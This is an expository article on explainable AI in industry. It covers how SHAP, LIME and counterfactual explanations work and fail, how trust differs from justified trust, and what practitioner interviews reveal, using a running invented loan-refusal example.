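# Explainable AI in Industry: What Practitioners Build and Whether It Earns Trust

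## Explanation tools, their audiences and the meaning of justified trust

Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods and tools meant to help people understand why a model produces its outputs. Companies apply them to models that score loan applications, inspect parts on a production line, rank job applicants or sort customer complaints. Many of these models are too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output, but customers, managers and regulators still ask for reasons. Practitioners, the people in companies who build, check, manage or design AI systems, often also want people to trust the system. An explanation can increase trust without giving anyone a good reason for it, so the tools and the trust need separate definitions.

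### One loan application, four explanations

Take an invented case. A person who earns £30,000 a year and has some debt asks a bank for a loan. A model trained on past loans estimates the chance of repayment, the estimate falls below the bank's threshold, and the bank refuses. Four kinds of explanation could accompany the refusal:

- A *feature attribution* gives each input a score for its share in the output: income lowered this applicant's estimate by 12 percentage points, existing debt lowered it by 5, and eight years with one employer raised it by 3.
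- A *counterfactual explanation* is a statement of what would have had to differ: with an income of £45,000, the applicant would have received an offer.
- An *interpretable model* is simple enough for a person to follow directly, so the rule itself is the explanation: refuse if income is below £45,000 and debt payments exceed a fifth of income.
- A *written rationale* is text that a language model produces along with its answer: the applicant's income is modest for this level of debt, which makes repayment less likely.

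The two income figures come from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed counterfactuals as a form of explanation. A refusal usually has several counterfactuals. Paying off a debt might reverse the decision as well as earning £15,000 more would, and the smallest change is not always the most useful to know. The two best-known feature attribution methods are SHAP, which approximates a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near one input.

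Feature attributions and counterfactuals are usually *post-hoc explanations*, which are computed after training for a model that was not designed to be readable. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to relying on them for such decisions. She argues that an explanation that matched the model completely could replace it, so a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. Even close agreement in outputs is not enough. Suppose, in Rudin's example, that a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions and wrongly attribute them to race, which the original never used. Such an explanation lacks *faithfulness*, the match between an explanation and what the model actually computes.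 Counterfactuals are less exposed to this objection, since anyone with access to the model can change an input such as income and run it again, but each one covers very little of the model's behaviour.

Rudin recommends using interpretable models instead, and finds that they often lose little or no accuracy on tables of meaningful data such as loan records. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME, that a model with five or ten inputs is inadequate for text. The disagreement has since narrowed. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, prefer interpretable models where they are feasible and accept that nobody knows how to build a large language model that way.

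Written rationales need the most caution because they read like an account of the model's reasoning but may not be one. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, treated them as unverified claims. They gave records from the lending platform LendingClub to three small open language models and to LightGBM, a conventional model that adds up many decision trees. They asked the language models whether each input made repayment more or less likely, and compared the answers with SHAP scores on a sample of 250 loans. All three answered that a higher ratio of debt to income makes repayment less likely. For one of them, Gemma-2-9B, the SHAP scores indicated that high ratios raised the predicted chance of repayment. The researchers read this as a fault in the self-explanation, but the mismatch shows only that the two accounts cannot both be right, and the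 SHAP scores were themselves approximations. They also call LightGBM "interpretable", although they allowed it up to 10,000 trees, too many for anyone to read. Companies use the word just as loosely, so claims that a model is interpretable should be checked against what a person could actually follow.

All the examples above except the interpretable model's rule are *local explanations*, which explain a single output. A *global explanation* describes the model's behaviour as a whole. In the LendingClub data, for instance, the most important input to LightGBM was the platform's own risk grade, with an importance score of 0.062 against 0.026 for annual income. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that an input that matters little overall may decide a particular case, and that one that matters a lot overall may have little effect on a particular case.

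### Who wants an explanation

Most of these methods were first made to help the people who build models. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) concludes that it is therefore often unclear whether they suit anyone else. Classifications of the other audiences vary. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) adopts an existing list of five: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. For companies, it helps to treat domain experts and executives as separate audiences too.

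| Audience | In the loan case | What they would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | The data scientists who built the model | Where does it go wrong, and does it use inputs it should not? |
| Domain experts | Credit-risk specialists | Do its patterns fit what lenders know about default? |
| Executives | The head of lending | Is it reliable enough for the bank to answer for? |
| Auditors and regulators | Internal audit, the banking supervisor | Can the bank document how decisions come about and show that they are lawful? |
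| People who act on the output | The loan officer | Should I follow this particular score? |
| People affected by it | The applicant | Why did the bank refuse, and what can I change? |

One explanation will rarely serve every audience. Regulators and auditors want formality and accountability, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that these can conflict with the simplicity end users want, the efficiency developers want and the trust-building managers need. The same person's needs also change over time. A doctor wants an overview of a risk model when first learning to use it, and later wants the reasons for one patient's score.

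The loan officer and the head of lending may mean different things by trust. The officer needs to find out whether to trust the score, while the head of lending may simply want officers and customers to trust it.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust* is a person's willingness to depend on a system when they could lose something if it fails. The loan officer who relies on a model risks approving someone who defaults, and the applicant risks an undeserved refusal or a higher interest rate. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task, when they have nothing to lose, does not measure trust.

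*Reliance* is the behaviour of following a system's output. Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that reliance and trust can exist without each other. For example, an officer may distrust a score but follow it because bank policy requires it. More reliance is not always better. *Appropriate reliance* means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. If the model is right nine times in ten, an officer who approves every recommendation without reading it will also be right nine times in ten, but will catch none of the errors.

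*Trustworthiness* is a property of the system, namely whether it deserves to be relied on for a given task. Jacovi and colleagues tie it to a "contract", an explicit or implicit expectation that the model must be able to meet. A loan model may be trustworthy for predicting default but not for avoiding discrimination, so whether a model is trustworthy depends on the contract.

*On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) uses a wider definition, under which a system is trustworthy to a person if it works properly and that person would be justified in believing so. A cancer detector may therefore be trustworthy to an engineer who understands it but not to an oncologist who doesn't, and an explanation can make it more trustworthy to the oncologist without changing its predictions. This definition is coherent, but it combines the quality of the model and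 the knowledge of the user in one term. The narrower definition separates them, which matters when a company reports that explanations made its system "more trustworthy", because the claim could refer to either.

*Justified trust*, which Jacovi and colleagues call warranted trust, is trust caused by the system's actual trustworthiness. To test for it, they propose measuring how much people trust a model, changing how good the model is, and then measuring trust again. The model can be damaged, improved or replaced with an oracle that is always right. Trust is warranted to the extent that it changes with the model's quality, and any remaining trust has some other source. A match between the level of trust and the quality of the model doesn't show that the trust is warranted, because the match could be a coincidence. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and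 transparency research?* (2022) repeats this point.

People can develop such trust by observing the model's behaviour, through a track record or a well-designed test, or by following its reasoning and finding that it fits their idea of good reasoning. Explanations mainly serve the second route, which requires users to already have some idea of what good reasoning about the task looks like. Companies easily overlook this requirement. An applicant who knows nothing about credit scoring cannot judge even a small, readable decision tree.

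### An empty explanation and a revealing one

Suppose the bank has a good model and prints beside each score that the algorithm calculated it from the applicant's details. That is true but doesn't explain the score. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested such sentences in a mock nutrition app with three groups of ten people. One group saw no explanations, one saw "placebic" ones (the app needs these details because the algorithm needs them), and one saw fuller ones. Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw placebic explanations and all ten who saw fuller ones. The researchers had scripted the meals and used no algorithm, so even the fuller explanations described a calculation that never took place.

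Groups of ten only hint at how people in general behave, but they make the bank's case easy to judge. If the bank replaced its good loan model with a bad one, the printed sentence would stay the same, and so would the trust it produced. That trust is unjustified, even though an officer who acts on it will do well as long as the good model stays in place. Jacovi and colleagues accept this result. They add that firms with large budgets tend to build both good models and attractive interfaces, so trust in an attractive interface may correlate with quality across many products without depending on it. The officer's trust can become justified after a year of watching which borrowers repay, because the officer then has a track record to go on.

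The opposite case is a bad model that loses trust because an explanation exposes its flaw. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built one by training an image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, eight right and two wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the model. After they saw the same pictures with LIME explanations, which highlighted the snow as the deciding region, only three still trusted it. The number who named snow as a likely cue rose from 12 to 25.

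This distrust looks justified. If the classifier had responded to the animal, the explanation would have highlighted the animal and the objection would have disappeared. But the experiment did not include such a classifier, so trust could also have fallen because students grow wary of any model on a second look, though the jump in correct diagnoses makes that less likely. Settling the matter would require showing explanations of both a good model and a bad one, and finding that trust rises for the good model and falls for the bad one.

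### The explainability-trust hypothesis

Much writing on XAI assumes that explaining a system helps people trust it. Kästner and colleagues collected examples of this assumption and named it the Explainability-Trust-Hypothesis: "Explainability is a suitable means for facilitating trust in a stakeholder." They reject it as a general claim because some experiments had found that explanations had no effect on trust, and others that they reduced it. They give three reasons why an explanation might not raise trust: the person may already trust the system as much as possible, the explanation may reveal a problem, or the person may be unable to understand or use it. Only the third is clearly a defect of the explanation, as one that reveals a problem has worked as it should.

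Others therefore argue that a good explanation should sometimes lower trust. Jacovi and colleagues say the field should aim to increase trust in models that deserve it and distrust in models that do not. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, also treat distrust as a separate dimension from trust. A loan officer can depend on a model and still watch it closely. To catch errors, the officer needs reasons not to rely on the model, and a lower level of trust does not supply them. The paper acknowledges that psychologists have tested this two-dimensional view very little.

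Ferrario and Loi (2022) also defend the hypothesis on philosophical grounds. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* supports the phrase "explainability fosters trust in AI" by linking the justification for thinking a system trustworthy to the need to monitor it during use. The argument is about when a person has good reason to stop checking a system, and it does not predict that users shown an explanation will report more trust. It is compatible with the rival view, because an explanation that exposes a flaw gives the person reason to keep checking.

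The assumption persists despite criticism. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of work on AI ethics, found that many papers expected explainability to "build trust", on unclear evidence, and rarely examined whether the explanations were accurate. The assumption appeared again in January 2026 in TRAIBER.NRW's *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized companies from a publicly funded German project for automotive suppliers. Its chapter on XAI concludes, without citing evidence, that companies with explainable systems win the trust of users and customers more quickly, save time in audits and reduce liability risks. The same chapter recommends using explanations to uncover bias and warns that a language model's justifications may sound plausible without being reliable. A company that followed this advice would sometimes find good reasons to trust its system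 less, but the chapter's conclusion does not mention that possibility.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory and computational tests can establish whether an explanation is faithful to a model, but not what people do with it. Interviews reveal why teams adopt explanations and who sees them, though they rely on the accounts of people who agreed to talk. Studies inside a single firm can follow a tool in daily use, but their findings may not apply to other firms. Surveys give proportions, whose reliability depends on the sample. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners who answered Moshkovitz and colleagues, 20 named trust as a goal of their explanations and four had run user studies. Companies' own reports document what they built, but companies have an interest in reporting good news. Legal documents establish what a firm must disclose, but the firm may disclose less, and people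 may not read all of what is required.

Only controlled experiments can apply the test for justified trust directly, by changing the model or the explanation and observing how people respond. Their weakness is that they differ from real work. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

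## How the common explanation methods work and where they fail

SHAP, LIME and counterfactual search all explain a prediction by changing the inputs, running the model again and recording how the output changes. They differ in which input changes they try, and many of their failures come from how people choose those changes.

### Shapley values with two inputs

Suppose that the bank's model outputs the risk of default and uses only two inputs, income and debt. For the refused applicant it predicts 0.80. Shapley values divide such a prediction among the inputs. The score for input $i$ is

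$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

- $F$ is the set of all inputs, and $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$, including the empty group.
- $v(S)$ is the average prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are known.
- The square bracket is the change in the prediction when $i$ becomes known as well.
- The fraction is a weight. If the inputs become known one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

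Suppose the predicted risk is 0.30 with neither input known, 0.40 with only income, 0.50 with only debt and 0.80 with both. Income raises the risk by 0.10 if it is added first and by 0.30 if it is added after debt. The two orders count equally, so income's score is the average, 0.20. Debt raises the risk by 0.20 if added first and by 0.40 if added second, so its score is 0.30. The scores add up to 0.50, the difference between the prediction with both inputs and the prediction with neither. But income raises the risk three times as much when debt is already known, and its single score of 0.20 doesn't show this.

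The starting value of 0.30 depends on a reference group. Most models cannot run with an input left blank, so "not known" means in practice that the calculation borrows values from other people and averages the results. Suppose those people were past borrowers, most of whom earn more than the applicant. The bank could instead use people it recently refused, most of whom earn less:

| | Compared with past borrowers | Compared with refused applicants |
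|---|---|---|
| Risk with neither input known | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Risk with income only | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Risk with debt only | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Risk with both | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Income's score | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Debt's score | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Income now lowers the risk instead of raising it, though the model and the applicant are the same. Both answers are right, because £30,000 is a low income among borrowers but fairly high among people the bank refused. But neither shows whether the prediction of 0.80 is correct, because the formula would divide up a badly wrong prediction in the same way.

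### How SHAP approximates them

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores add up to the prediction, a missing input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes to depend on it more.

Exact calculation is rarely practical because the number of groups doubles with every input. Two inputs give four groups, and twenty give more than a million. Kernel SHAP, a version that works on any model, therefore uses a sample:

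1. Draw some of the possible groups of inputs.
2. For each group, keep the applicant's values for the inputs in it and fill in the rest from a background dataset, such as past applications.
3. Run the model on these artificial cases and average the results.
4. Fit a weighted linear regression to the averages. Lundberg and Lee derived weights that make its coefficients approximate the Shapley values.

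Filling in missing inputs with other people's values treats the inputs as independent, which they seldom are. It may combine this applicant's £30,000 income with somebody else's £900,000 mortgage and run the model on a person who doesn't exist. Lundberg and Lee's original definition avoids this by averaging only over people who match the applicant on the known inputs, but it can give credit to an input the model doesn't use. Suppose a model uses only income, and postcode predicts income perfectly. Anyone who knows the postcode then knows the income, so the two inputs share the credit equally. If the inputs are treated as independent, income gets all the credit.

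Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object to giving scores to inputs the model doesn't use. They conclude that the uniqueness proof means little in practice, because there are many ways to turn a model into a Shapley calculation and they give very different results. An auditor needs the independence version to find out whether the model reads the postcode, but could learn something from the original definition about whether postcode predicts the model's decisions. Readers may not be able to tell from a chart labelled "SHAP" which version it shows.

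The choice of background data can change the scores even for a trivial model. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) gives the example of a model that adds up four numbers. Against a background of zeros, an input of 3 scores 3. Against 100 points drawn evenly from 0 to 10, which average about 5, the same input scores about −2. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tables of data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the scores. An income of zero, for example, is an extreme case, though zero might be a sensible baseline for a pixel.

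*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that this dependence on the baseline is a fault only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the scores as the only correct ones. Otherwise, scores computed with different baselines just answer different questions. This seems right, but it makes whoever presents the explanation responsible for stating the baseline. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) points out that readers need access to the background data to interpret the scores usefully. An applicant who sees "income: −0.05" without the words "compared with people we refused" will probably conclude that the bank considers £30,000 a good income.

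Even with the background dataset fixed, SHAP scores can vary between runs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) identifies three sources of randomness that are hard to separate: which feature groups the software samples, which background rows it uses to fill in the missing features, and how the model's training turned out.

### Why LIME's answers vary

LIME generates several thousand random variations on the applicant, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to those closest to the original. It then fits a simple model to the weighted results, usually a linear one with only a few inputs, and presents the coefficients as the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues write this as

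$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the original model, $g$ is a candidate from a family $G$ of simple models, and $\pi_x$ is the weighting by closeness to the applicant $x$. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ in that neighbourhood, and $\Omega$ penalises a complicated $g$.

Because the variations are random, two runs on the same applicant can give different answers. *S-LIME* (2021) demonstrates this with a breast cancer dataset and a model made of 500 decision trees. In 100 runs on a single case, LIME selected only three inputs consistently, and even their order changed. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this instability the most frequent criticism of the method. Fixing the random seed makes every run identical but only hides the problem, since another seed would give a different answer. Drawing more variations helps but requires running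 the model more often.

Generating more variations cannot determine how large the neighbourhood should be. Suppose that risk drops sharply at an income of £45,000 and is flat everywhere else. Income then has no effect in a narrow neighbourhood around £30,000, but a large effect in one wide enough to include £45,000. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* shows that local approximations can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance even when the model has only one variable.

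### Searching for the nearest different outcome

Counterfactual search starts from the output the applicant wants and looks for the closest input that produces it. The same paper defines the task as

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

where $x$ is the applicant, $x'$ is an altered version of the applicant, $y'$ is the desired output and $d$ is the distance between the two versions. The first term penalises missing the desired output and the second penalises large changes. The software raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. It can get stuck on a solution that is merely better than its neighbours, so the paper recommends starting from several random points.

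The result depends heavily on how $d$ compares inputs with different units, such as pounds of income and years in a job. The paper's first attempt used plain squared distance with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and admission test score. When it searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction, the suggested grade averages included −1.6 and 8.4, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 4. Dividing each change by how much that input typically varies removed the absurd grades. Using absolute instead of squared differences also concentrated the changes in fewer inputs, which made them easier to read.

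Some suggestions were still impossible to follow. For the two Black students among the five examples, the nearest counterfactual gave them a higher test score and made them white. This is useless as advice, but it is good evidence that the model's predictions depend on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of many ways to change the outcome.

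A developer can forbid changes to race or age. Links between inputs are harder to handle, because the formula treats the inputs as independent. An applicant who needs to earn £45,000 may have to change jobs, and would then lose the credit for eight years with one employer.

### When methods disagree

Since these methods try different changes, they often rank the inputs differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies who regularly used such methods. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all accepted that the raw scores of different methods are not comparable. They were concerned when methods picked different top inputs, ranked them in a different order or gave them opposite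 signs. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods that use gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each input changes. On tabular data and text, they increased the number of samples until the results settled, so randomness between runs explains little of the disagreement they found there. One dataset contained seven inputs about each criminal defendant and a rating of high or low risk from COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts. For a neural network trained on this dataset, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for multiple defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked regions of a picture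 very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In a linear model, the gradient for income is the weight the model puts on income. SHAP multiplies that weight by the difference between the applicant's income and the average, so an applicant with an exactly average income scores zero however large the weight is. Both numbers are faithful to the model, so anyone asking whether income "mattered" has to decide which one is relevant.

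Few practitioners seem to choose between explanations by checking them against the model. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half from industry and half from universities, pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time and the least popular method 7% of the time. Their reasons included the method's theory or publication date (33% of cases), a match with their own intuition (32%), and the suitability of LIME and SHAP for tabular data (23%). Relying on intuition is especially risky, because people then tend to choose the explanation that makes the model look reasonable and discard the one that might have revealed a fault.

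Fourteen of the participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb to resolve them, five had no method, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The paper's headline finding that 86% had no principled approach is based on these 14 people, so the exact percentage means little. Later evidence is consistent with the finding, however. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 18 had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 10 because of rigorous research behind it. Eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* and found that SHAP was a common choice because it is free and easy to use, although the interviewees knew the criticisms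 and doubted its reliability.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This could be worthwhile if the resulting model is simpler. Agreement alone is weak evidence that the explanations are correct, because two methods can fail in the same way.

### What attributions cannot reveal

Some of these limits would remain even if the software computed every score exactly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that two models can behave in opposite ways near an applicant and still receive the same attribution. The result covers SHAP and other methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and linear if the scores for a sum of two models equal the sums of their separate scores.

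SHAP compares an applicant with a whole reference group, so it can give income the same score in two models that treat a small raise differently. In one model, risk might fall steadily as income rises, while in the other it falls overall but rises briefly just above £30,000. Earning £1,000 more would then help an applicant on £30,000 under the first model and hurt them under the second. Someone who has only the SHAP score can only guess which model they face.

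Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, generalise this argument. They start with all the models that fit what the user already knows and give the observed prediction. An explanation rules out some of these models, and they call it informative if this reduces the patterns of predictions that the remaining models can produce on some random sample of other cases. An explanation that meets this definition may still be of no practical use, because it may rule out only a few patterns.

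Common explanation methods are uninformative when the model can be arbitrarily complex. This is true of SHAP scores for decision trees of unlimited depth and of gradients for differentiable functions in general. A deep enough tree can change its output in a tiny region without changing it anywhere else. So for any list of other applicants, one could build a tree that treats them completely differently but still gives this applicant the same prediction and SHAP scores. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the result holds for any finite number of them.

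The same methods become informative when the user knows that the model is simple, for instance that its trees have limited depth. A counterfactual is informative even for a complex model if it is certain to be the nearest one, because every closer point must then have the original outcome. Practical search methods do not guarantee that they find the nearest one.

These theorems cover tabular data and concern what a user can rule out with certainty. Real models are rarely as irregular as the ones constructed for the proofs, and a data scientist may reasonably assume that a model is fairly smooth. But that assumption depends on knowledge about the model that the explanation does not provide. Günther and colleagues recommend adding information about the model's complexity or stability to the explanation, and they accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for debugging.

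*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose salary and monthly bank deposits carry almost the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies on salary, and another an equally accurate model that relies on deposits. A ranking that is faithful to each model changes between runs, so it isn't stable, while a ranking that stays the same is unfaithful to one of the models. The researchers checked the proof with the software Lean. They propose averaging the scores over many models, which makes the scores stable but gives up on ranking the correlated inputs against each other.

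These limits apply to honestly computed explanations, but people can also manipulate explanations, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019).

### Can an explanation show that a refusal was wrong?

A rejected loan applicant who believes the bank made a mistake needs evidence about that particular decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examine whether standard explanations can provide it. They distinguish two ways a refusal can be wrong by the bank's own standards: either the applicant would have repaid, or the applicant's true details put the risk of default below the bank's limit and the model misjudged it.

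When a bank rejects a loan applicant, counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors (a method that finds a rule sufficient for the decision) can at best show that the model makes a mistake on the applicant or on similar cases. They can't establish that the rejection itself was wrong. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the bank would have approved somebody with £100 more income. If two such similar people should get the same decision, the bank has made a mistake, but the mistake could be the approval. Similarly, LIME might indicate that asking for a larger loan improves the chance of approval. That looks like a fault in the model, but it doesn't follow that this applicant should have got the loan. Both arguments also rely on the user's intuition, which may be wrong. For example, a lender can have good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently.

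Most models make errors somewhere, so this is weak evidence for overturning a decision. The paper proposes three kinds that would be stronger:

- *Conflicting models.* If the bank retrains its model 100 times, changing only choices it has no strong reason to prefer, and 30 versions approve the applicant, the probability that a randomly chosen version misjudges the applicant is at least about 30%. This assumes that the bank's data about the applicant are correct.
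- *Incorrect data.* The applicant shows that the bank recorded a wrong debt, and running the model with the right one reverses the decision.
- *Overlooked evidence.* The applicant presents relevant facts that the model had no input for, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.

The first requires the bank to train more models, and the second requires it to disclose its data and let the applicant try other values. A SHAP chart provides none of the three, although a list of the values the model used would help with the second.

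### Gross errors and the case for interpretable models

Defenders of these methods can reply that an imperfect explanation can still expose a serious fault, as with the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow around them. Ribeiro and colleagues also describe a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94% of test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. In the training data, 99% of the posts with that word were about atheism. On a separate collection of websites, the classifier was right only 57% of the time. A version trained without many of these clues was right 69% of the time on the websites, though it had scored lower on the original test, at 89%. When the researchers showed people without machine learning expertise explanations from both classifiers, most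 picked the second as the better one.

Explanations can help with debugging even when they are unreliable. If an explanation suggests that a model relies on a suspicious input, an engineer can remove the input, retrain the model and see what happens. A false lead does no harm. A reassuring explanation is much less useful, because a model with a hidden fault could have produced it too. Similarly, the experts interviewed by Fresz and colleagues thought that explanations could reveal biases and failures during development but would contribute little to certification, which needs complete and correct information about a system.

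Rudin also argues for interpretable models on practical grounds, because a black box with a separate explanation gives engineers two models to troubleshoot instead of one. She claims that interpretable models lose little accuracy, based partly on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms her team tried there differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and the team gained far more by being able to understand the results and correct the data. For predicting re-arrest, she reports that three rules based on age and past crimes are as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If people mistyped 1% of those entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms would contain an error.

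Krishna and colleagues' experiments happen to support her. On the COMPAS data, a logistic regression, which just adds up weighted inputs, was right 84% of the time, the same as the neural network whose explanations often conflicted. On the German credit data, the logistic regression was right 74% of the time and the neural network 70%, but with only 200 test cases, that difference could be due to chance.

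Rudin argues that companies keep using black boxes partly for commercial reasons. A firm that charges for each prediction would struggle to sell three rules that anyone could copy. Language models are a harder case, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) extends her argument to them. It accepts that a post-hoc method can succeed in principle but argues that nothing guarantees it will, because ordinary training rewards a model for good predictions and not for being explainable.

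A model's rule can be readable and still be wrong. Several readable rules may fit the bank's data equally well, and the bank might have approved the loan under a different one.

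## Interviews across many companies

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020), an early study of how companies use explanations, drew on interviews with about fifty people from roughly thirty organisations. Most of the explanations they described were for the engineers who built the model, mainly to help them find faults in it, which even imperfect explanations can do. Few explanations reached the people affected by the model.

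### Explanations for engineers and experts

Bhatt and colleagues spoke to two groups. The first was about twenty data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. Fiddler Labs, which sells such tools, led the interviews and asked how they worked, what gave them trouble, and whether explanations would help. The data scientists wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs, which inputs they could drop, and whether incoming data had drifted from the training data in ways that affected the predictions. Some also needed reasons to give to customers who complained, or material for internal audits at financial firms. A vendor that asks people whether explanations would help encourages them to say yes, so these interviews are better evidence of the data scientists' problems than of whether explanations would solve them.

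The second group, about thirty people at some twenty organisations, had experience with explanations. Most of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, and only about half were companies. The researchers asked which explanations each organisation used, who saw them, and how it decided when to use them. Feature attribution was by far the most common type, usually as Shapley values. Nobody reported deploying global explanations, though some studied them. Engineers were the most common audience, followed by domain experts such as loan officers and content moderators.

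The paper lists eight of these uses in detail. In five, the audience was engineers, including those who test models before release. In the other three, it was loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. In all eight, the organisation judged the explanations by a mathematical criterion. For the loan officers, the criterion was completeness, which requires the scores to add up. Exact Shapley values meet this criterion by definition, but meeting it doesn't show that a loan officer understood the scores or made better decisions with them.

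The organisations had several reasons for not showing explanations to customers. Some methods were too slow to run while a customer waited, and it was hard to generate counterfactuals that a person could follow. Three organisations raised privacy concerns, since an explanation can reveal information about the model or the people in its training data. Many also lacked a clear idea of what the explanation was for. One research scientist said that explainability was "strongly advised and marketed by higher-ups", and in some places it had become a formality.

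Organisations generally judged an explanation by whether it matched the intuition of domain experts. This works when the expert has good reason to be confident. One company trained two detectors on the same videos of drivers' faces, one for smiles and one for raised cheeks. Heat maps showed that the cheek detector relied on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. It was obvious that the detector should have used the cheeks instead, so the mismatch exposed a fault in the model.

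Explanations are harder to judge in credit risk, because a surprising one may mean that the model is wrong, that the explanation is unfaithful, or that the expert has overlooked a real pattern. Agreement with the expert is also weak evidence for an explanation if the organisation chose the explanation method because its results tended to agree with experts.

### A lender's percentages and an insurer's outliers

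Two of the cases show how explanations intended for customers ended up staying inside the firm. The paper calls the first firm Organisation A. It helped financial institutions explain their credit-risk models, and its process had four steps:

1. The institution's data scientists trained a model until it was accurate enough.
2. Risk analysts stress-tested the model and reviewed its Shapley values, to check that it relied on the same inputs a person would use.
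3. Loan officers and other decision-makers looked at the model's outputs and decided whether to override them.
4. Organisation A generated Shapley values for the outputs.

If officers followed that order in daily work, they decided before the scores existed, so the scores could document their decisions but not improve them.

Customer support staff could convert the scores into percentages and tell an applicant, for example, that "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Organisation A hoped to show applicants these explanations directly but did not yet do so. The percentages depend on which group the applicant is compared with. For the applicant on £30,000, income scored 0.20 and debt 0.30 in comparison with past borrowers, so income accounts for 40% of the decision. In comparison with people the bank had refused, the scores were −0.05 and 0.35, so income accounts for 12.5%. An applicant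 who hears only the percentage cannot tell which comparison the bank made.

Organisation A preferred Shapley values to LIME because LIME's explanations were unexpected and didn't fit human intuition. But a poor fit with intuition could equally have been a sign of a problem in the model. LIME's random variation between runs would have been a better reason to avoid it. The firm also planned a global explanation, averaging the Shapley values of everyone with the same outcome, so that analysts could see which inputs mattered most among people the model refused.

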